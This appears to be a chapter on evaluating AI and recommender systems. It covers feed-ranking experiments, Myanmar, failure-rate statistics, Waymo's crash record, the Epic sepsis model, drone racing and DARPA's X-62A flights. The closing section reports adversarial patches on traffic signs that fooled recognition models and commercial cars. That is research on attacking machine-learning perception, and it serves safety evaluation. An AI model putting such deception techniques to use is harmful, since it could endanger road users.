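A later experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal Science in 2025 under a new title), targeted hostile posts directly. The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed and re-ordered it within seconds. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four. The extension deleted nothing from the feed (Stanford University, 2025).

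The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, and the extension left every feed unchanged for the first three days. In one part of the experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which saw 91% fewer of them than its control group. This group ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other part, a group with extra hostile posts in its feeds became 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of growth in hostility between American parties.

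The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The two halves of the experiment moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which gives some support to the result. Participants also reported less anger while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, but the researchers could not detect this after the experiment ended.

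The changes had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. The researchers take this as a sign that platforms could reduce hostility at little commercial cost. That may be true, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would care about losses much too small for a study of this size to detect.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports an experiment with X's own algorithm. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, and paid them to stay on it. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment measured the effects both of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

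Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For instance, 40.9% of those who switched to the algorithm had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had almost no effect (0.02 standard deviations). This part of the experiment had three times as many participants, so a small sample does not explain the result. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

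### Why the results differ

These findings look contradictory, but the experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Affective polarisation | Views on policy and current events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change in polarisation on issues |
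| Nyhan and colleagues | About a third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change in ideological extremity |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1 week | About 2 degrees either way | Not a main outcome |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on (X) | 7 weeks | No significant change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
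| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off (X) | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |

Turning off a recommendation algorithm may not undo its effect. X's algorithm showed people more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched it on. Someone who has used the algorithm for years has already chosen whom to follow under its influence, and still follows those accounts after it is turned off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why the experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no effect.

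This explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older and better educated than the rest. The researchers adjusted for such differences but acknowledge that these users may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as a stronger desire for control.

Results also depend on what a study changes in the feed. A chronological feed on Facebook contained less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and the effects of such changes could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed little except the number of hostile posts, which they cut drastically in the group shown fewer. Their result shows that such posts can affect how people feel about the opposing party, but not how much X's normal ranking does so. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect when they compared that ranking with a chronological feed.

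The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary of the 2026 study, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while party identity may take far longer. The platforms also differ in how much political content appears on them. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, but nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X.

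The experiments that found no effect could have missed effects as small as those later experiments found. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out only shifts of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the shifts on X were between 0.08 and 0.12. An effect that small might still decide a close election if it changed votes, though none of these experiments showed that it did.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people on a platform while everyone else's stayed the same. They therefore could not detect what happens when millions of people learn which kinds of posts the algorithm promotes and start writing more of them.

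### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

The most serious accusation against a recommender concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Posts that dehumanised the Rohingya had circulated for years on Facebook, and most internet users in Myanmar hardly used any other site. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred, and called the company's response slow and ineffective.

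*The Social Atrocity* (Amnesty International, 2022) argued that Meta not only hosted hateful posts but also spread them to more people, because its ranking software favoured posts that drew engagement and hateful posts drew a lot of it.

Facebook had conceded part of the case in November 2018, when it published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR. It accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to stir up division and incite violence. It had already banned the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and it hired more reviewers who could read Burmese. These steps mostly concern *moderation*, the removal of posts that break the rules. A company can fail badly at moderation whether or not its ranking makes things worse.

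There is strong evidence that people used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya. Ranking by engagement probably spread some of these posts further than a chronological feed would have, since anger draws replies, but we can't estimate how much further from the audit of Twitter, which involved American users in another year. It is hardest to establish whether the extra spread led to violence that would not otherwise have happened. Myanmar had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived, and the army carried out the campaign. Soldiers also ran Facebook pages under false identities, and these could have reached their followers under any ranking.

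The size of Facebook's contribution will probably never be known, because nobody can rerun 2017 with a different feed, but it may not have been small. Experiments that find slight average shifts among Americans are a poor guide to a country on the edge of mass violence, where influencing a few armed people may be enough.

### Court cases over harm to young users

American courts have begun to decide whether platforms harmed particular young people. In a California case, a young woman identified as K.G.M. said that she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. In 2025 the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, allowed the case to go to trial, which required only that a jury could reasonably find in K.G.M.'s favour. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, and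 awarded her about $6 million. The same month, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The companies disputed the verdicts and said they would appeal.

The California jury ruled on causation, but only for one person, and a civil jury has to find a claim only more likely true than not. The case also covered the apps' whole design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, so the verdict doesn't show how much harm the ranking did. The New Mexico case was largely about what Meta had told the public.

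Experiments in which people give up Facebook for a while find only small average benefits, but these are consistent with severe harm to a minority of users and so do not contradict the California verdict. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports such an experiment, run during the 2022 French presidential election, and combines its results with those of earlier studies. In the combined results, leaving Facebook raised well-being by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. That average could come from a slight benefit to everybody, or from a gain of a whole standard deviation for one person in twenty and nothing for the rest.

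### Harm without an accident

If a detector at a level crossing misses a car, investigators know where and when it failed, and they can examine the recording. A recommendation feed may harm someone through thousands of posts over several years, none of which would count as an error by itself. The recommender may have worked as designed, correctly predicting that the user would keep looking. Friends, school, news and other apps also affect the user during those years, so studying one person's life rarely shows what effect the feed had.

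Comparing large groups can reveal such harm, but outsiders usually need the company's help to do it. Companies rarely give it, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Browser extensions only partly solve this problem, since the one Piccardi and colleagues used worked on X's website but not in its phone app. A platform can also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. To measure how ranking changes what people write, a company would probably have to alter the feeds of whole towns or regions and follow them for years, whereas a shop can learn in about a week whether its kettle suggestions work.

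## Why does a high average score not show that a system is safe?

A shop can adopt a new recommender once a large trial shows that customers buy more on average. If the new version makes an absurd suggestion to one customer in a million, the average hardly changes and the shop loses almost nothing. Flight-control software, which turns a pilot's commands into movements of the wings and tail, needs evidence that catastrophic failures are extremely rare. Engineers would reject a new version that gives a smoother ride but loses control of the aircraft once in a million hours, because they commonly aim for at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

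Machine learning suits the shop's problem better than the airline's because training usually minimises average error. A rare error adds little to that average, even if it would kill someone. Suppose engineers test two detectors for use in a car on the same 10,000 images, ten of which show a child in the road.

| Invented figures | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Children missed, out of 10 | 10 | 0 |
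| False alarms, out of 9,990 other images | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Detector A never raises an alarm, yet it gets the higher score. The engineers can correct the scoring by counting a missed child as heavily as, say, 1,000 false alarms, which gives A a penalty of 10,000 and B a penalty of 50. But they still have only ten children to judge B by, and a detector that misses 26% of children would have about a 5% chance of catching all ten.

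### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector examines a million objects, of which 100 are targets. It finds 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

| | Targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%. Yet the detector classifies 99% of the objects correctly, and a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

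The false alarms outnumber the true ones because the *base rate*, the share of targets among all the objects, is so low. If engineers had tested the same detector on 500 targets and 500 other objects, it would have raised 500 alarms, and 495 of them, or 99%, would have been right. That share would be much lower in use, where targets are rarer. For half the alarms to be right at the real base rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 of the other objects, instead of one in 100.

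How much false alarms matter depends on what people do with an alarm. If the objects are suitcases and a guard opens each one flagged, 10,000 searches may be acceptable to find 99 hidden weapons. If a drone attacks everything the detector flags, it attacks 9,999 non-targets. A second detector with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 100 and keep 98 of the true ones, but only if its errors were independent of the first detector's.

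### How long a system must run without failing

Engineers can work out how much failure-free testing they need before they can claim that a system is safe. Let p be the highest failure rate they will accept, expressed as the chance of failure in one trial. A trial might be an hour of flight or a mile of driving. If the true rate is exactly p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want n to be large enough that a system this bad would get through by luck no more than 5% of the time:

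(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3,

**n ≈ 3/p**

If the system gets through n trials without failing, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p. This means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing all n trials. The chance that this particular system is safe enough also depends on how good such systems tend to be, so it may not be 95%.

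To show that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 trials, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is often practical. To show that it fails catastrophically no more than once per billion flight hours, they need about 3 billion hours without such a failure. That would take one aircraft flying nonstop about 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft 340 years. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to about 4,700 trials and 4.7 billion hours.

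The rule rests on several assumptions. The trials must be independent, and a thousand landings on the same runway on calm afternoons provide little more evidence than one. The software must stay unchanged, because an update produces a different program and, strictly, the count starts again. The test conditions must represent those of actual use. Miles driven on dry roads, for example, provide little evidence about driving in snow, and such a gap between test and use is called distribution shift. Somebody must also notice every failure, which is hard if a wrong output does no visible harm during the test.

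### Why fixing bugs and adding backups is not enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests. They considered systems that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running one copy of such a system would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies would shorten the average wait to 114 years. The calculation uses only the software's inputs and outputs, so it applies to a neural network as much as to handwritten code.

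Butler and Finelli tested whether engineers could shorten the wait by fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met their target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, so engineers wait longer to find it. Finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

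Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and let the versions vote. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one version's failures come from a misunderstanding both teams share, both versions fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. To rule out even rare shared failures, engineers would need about as much testing as they had hoped to avoid by using several versions.

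They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. Flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, don't qualify. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case and may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard, though he agrees that quantifying it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

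Flight software can still be safe, since a program may be far more reliable than anyone can prove by running it. But confidence in it has to come largely from other evidence, such as how engineers designed it, reviewed it and limited what it can do. This evidence is harder to get for a neural network, which nobody can read line by line.

### How many miles a driverless car would need

Cars fail more often than aircraft, so the required tests are shorter. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the failure-free rule, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that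 distance. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

That distance would show only that the cars were no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it would take to measure the failure rate to within 20%, and to show that cars were safer than people if they were in fact 20% safer.

| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
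|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than for people, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring a rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, and at the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The last row gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

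The sums show why a company may have good evidence about injuries long before it has good evidence about deaths. A bad system is also much easier to identify than a good one, because rejecting it doesn't take millions of miles of driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver, and had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for.

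### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo runs taxis without a human driver in several American cities. It has by far the largest published record, with 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Over those miles, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

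The percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three serious crashes where they would have had 58. If we treat the human figures as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. Chance therefore cannot explain the difference, although an unfair comparison could.

To make the comparison fairer, Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because, by a national estimate, police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. That correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. The crash reports are public because companies must file them with the US road-safety regulator, and Waymo publishes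 the rest of the data so others can repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, reports an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles.

Researchers outside the company have reached a similar result by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of driverless-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. This removed the tiny scrapes that companies must report but human drivers usually don't.

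| | Waymo's own analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, people | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |
| 95% confidence interval | About 79% to 85% (calculated from the counts) | 68% to 89% |

The rates differ because the two analyses count injuries differently, but the reductions are nearly the same. Teoh and colleagues found 64 crashes of any severity involving driverless Waymo cars, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

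The agreement is reassuring, but the analyses are not fully independent, because both rely on crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that it published. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, which left fewer people to injure. The empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's cars also had fewer crashes. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published how many miles each group drove on such roads, so Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this.

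Crash rates based on only a few crashes are hard to interpret. The IIHS sample included three Waymo crashes with cyclists. That rate was 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval ran from 62% below to 269% above. In Waymo's newer data, which cover more than five times the mileage, the rate of injury crashes with cyclists was 86% below the human rate.

### What the record shows about deaths

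Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

Waymo's larger total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths, and there has been at least one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit them, according to a Tucson news article, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo may well have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes people killed by other drivers. The human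 rate also covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. This estimate is rough because Waymo's recent miles come from different years and partly from different places. It suggests that a count of deaths would now be informative, though not enough to measure Waymo's death rate precisely. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It counts fatal crashes among the roughly three serious crashes, but leaves out any crash for which it could not get the police report.

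The company has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, the software avoided 100% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, since the software is never drunk or distracted. But a set of human drivers' crashes cannot include new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

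Waymo's results are also weak evidence about other companies, most of which publish few or no mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to the regulator, and therefore compares only the mix of crash types. A company with a smaller share of its crashes at junctions than human drivers have could still have more junction crashes per mile.

### Is it enough to be safer than people?

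Some people object that this demands too much of machines. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record. Delay can also lead to deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, ask how to weigh small risks now against larger gains later, since early use may help developers improve the cars. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 100 people a year in some city and an available system would injure 80. If the city waits five years for a nearly perfect system, 100 more people will be seriously injured.

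The objection is persuasive about how safe a car should be. Occasional crashes alone are not a reason to keep a system off the road if it would replace drivers who crash more. But the human standard only supplies a value for p, and someone still has to show that the system meets it. Fatal crashes are so rare with human drivers that showing this takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. It would take far longer for airliners, where trained crews and existing automation very rarely fail.

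An examiner can pass a teenager after a short driving test, without any such evidence, by relying on what we know about millions of earlier drivers, who saw and reacted in much the same way. A new driving system has no such history, so a short test could miss a gross weakness like KataGo's.

Whether a driverless car counts as safe also depends on which drivers it is compared with. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower rate does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and one driven by a sober professional would want a comparison with professional drivers, but Waymo says there are no public data on taxi drivers good enough to make it. The human average also changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because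 of better-designed vehicles, so a system that only just matched the 1994 rate would have been worse than the 2013 average.

Even a fair comparison with human drivers compares averages, so it does not measure the risk of a correlated failure, such as a faulty software update that reaches a whole fleet. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software, so they describe its past record better than the safety of the next release. The company says it assesses each release before using it, but outsiders cannot check that assessment by counting crashes until cars have driven many miles with the new software.

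Waymo has probably met the human standard for injuries by a wide margin on the city streets where it operates. IIHS president David Harkey called its cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). But none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, and the published rates leave out freeways. In May 2026 Waymo stopped its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites.

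## What happens when conditions change or an opponent chooses the inputs?

A good safety record is evidence only about conditions like those in which the system earned it. Suppose a farmer fits a gate with a weighing plate and a small program. The gate should open for sheep and stay shut for dogs. The farmer trains the program in autumn, when the dogs weigh about 20 kg and the sheep about 70 kg. For an animal weighing w kilograms, the trained program calculates

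P(sheep) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w − 45)/5))

This gives 99.3% for a 70 kg sheep and 0.7% for a 20 kg dog, and the gate works all winter. By late spring, some lambs weigh 20 kg. The program classifies each one as a dog with 99.3% confidence, and the gate stays shut. This is distribution shift, because the animals on the plate no longer resemble those in the training data.

If a 95 kg calf steps on the plate, the program labels it a sheep with 99.995% confidence. Its confidence depends only on how far the weight is from 45 kg, so it can be higher for an animal unlike any in the training data than for an ordinary sheep. An image classifier uses thousands of measurements instead of one, but it too can output only the labels its developers gave it, and ordinary training does little to lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

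### Limits on where a system may work

A board game is a closed domain, because its rules define every position that can occur. Even so, a program that plays one can have weaknesses, as the attacks on KataGo showed. A street is an open domain, because nobody can list everything that might appear on it, such as a sofa that has fallen off a lorry or a child in a costume. A battlefield is also open, and some people there want the system to fail.

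Engineers can make an open domain more manageable by stating the *operating conditions* in which a system may work. For a driverless car, these might include certain streets, a top speed and no heavy snow. They test the car under those conditions and design it to stop or refuse a trip outside them. Waymo did something similar when it withdrew its cars from freeways while it worked on how they handle construction sites. Such restrictions make the test results more relevant but the car less useful.

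It also works only if somebody thought of the condition that matters and the system can detect when that condition no longer holds. The farmer might have specified dry weather and one animal at a time without thinking of lambs.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score was high. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

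Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A coin toss would have an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

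Distribution shift explains only part of this gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model can score well against that definition by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has missed it. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Epic responded that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss even more cases, and the AUROC would still be 0.63 because it does not depend on the threshold.

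The COVID-19 pandemic was a clearer case of changing conditions. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

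Conditions also differ between hospitals and change slowly. The first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, which covers more than 800,000 encounters. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, which researchers trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

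Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It used a new definition of sepsis and could be trained further on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained the second version on their own records.

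| AUROC | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| University of Michigan | 0.63 (2018–2019) | 0.82 (2024–2025) |
| Four health systems, including Michigan (2023–2025) | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

The second version was better at every site, and this time the results were in line with Epic's figures. The sites still differed a lot. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37, and 74% to 87% of the patients flagged at those thresholds did not develop sepsis. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. This is a sensible operating condition, but 10% to 30% of sepsis cases did not meet it.

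The result also depends on how researchers count. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local training. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they judged predictions hour by hour, with 24 false alerts for every true one. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.84 with local training on a similar hour-by-hour measure, and no decline over about six months. Local training therefore probably helps, though the two tests took place at different hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study whether the alerts save lives. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

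### From simulated races to real ones

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, learned to fly in simulation by trial and error, much as game-playing programs do. In 2022 it became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level human pilots in head-to-head races.

A simulator can give a controller the drone's exact position, but a real drone has to estimate its position from a camera and motion sensors, and those estimates contain errors. Swift's developers recorded real flights with a motion-capture system, a set of cameras around the room that tracks the drone precisely, and used the recordings to model the errors. Few places outside a laboratory have such equipment. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a later drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

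In April 2025 a competition in Abu Dhabi banned all outside tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, a single-camera drone from Delft University of Technology that reached about 100 km/h and knocked out three human world champions. None of the three has a recorded finishing time in the race they lost, and the drone has none in the final, so human mistakes may have contributed to its wins. But the drone was also faster, finishing its first two knockout races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the human times recorded in other heats ranged from 19.14 to 24.07 seconds.

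The Delft team prepared the controller for real flight by varying properties such as drag and motor response in the simulator, often by 40% or 50%, so that the controller could not rely on any exact value. After a crash or repair, they also flew the track with a slower, safer controller and used the images from that flight to work out the camera's new angle.

Their simulator predicted lap times well but was worse at predicting crashes, because it did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision-based position estimates. Every controller finished about 90% of its flights in simulation, but the one that won the competition's time trial finished five of seven real flights. Both crashes happened because hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, making its readings badly wrong. The team added a check that replaced implausible readings with calculated ones, and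 the next three flights succeeded. The software also discarded camera data that did not fit the expected position of the gates, which let the drone finish the course with half its images corrupted.

The drone still depends on rectangular gates, and it cannot detect other aircraft. In a separate race between four AI drones, it flew into one of the others.

### What the X-62A flights showed

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a similar project with fighter aircraft. Its AI programs first fought dogfights (close-range air combat) in simulated F-16s. In under three years they were flying a real one, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). That aircraft, the X-62A, is an F-16 modified to test experimental software. It first flew with the AI in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought a practice dogfight against an F-16 with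 a human pilot.

To move the AI pilot from the simulator to the aircraft, the team added safety algorithms and practised defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that two human pilots stayed in the cockpit and that engineers changed the software overnight between flights. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. DARPA said the aircraft never broke the safety norms that human pilots follow.

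This is good evidence that a learned controller can fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres under close supervision, but weak evidence about its reliability. The software kept changing, and even if it hadn't, 21 flights without a disaster would rule out only a disaster rate above about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

The flights show still less about combat. Both aircraft were F-16s, they fought within sight of each other, and the human pilot also had to avoid a collision. A real enemy might fire a missile from far beyond visual range, attack in a group or jam the radar. DARPA presented the dogfights mainly as a test of whether pilots could trust AI to fly a fighter safely. It has since moved on to flying AI on standard F-16s adapted for automated control.

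### When somebody wants the system to fail

Some ways of deceiving a sensor are much older than AI. Camouflage makes a target look like its background, and a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, makes something worthless look like a target. Jamming uses radio noise to drown out a signal, such as one from a navigation satellite or a drone's operator. Machine learning made another method possible, in which an attacker designs a pattern to exploit how a particular model processes images. The pattern may look harmless to a person.

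Researchers have tested such patterns on roads. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that printed patches on traffic signs fooled a sign-recognition model close to 80% of the time when the attackers knew the model, though the patches were small A4 prints. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests in which drivers took commercial cars past specially designed signs ten times in each scenario. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or children-crossing warning. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon and did not measure whether the car braked.

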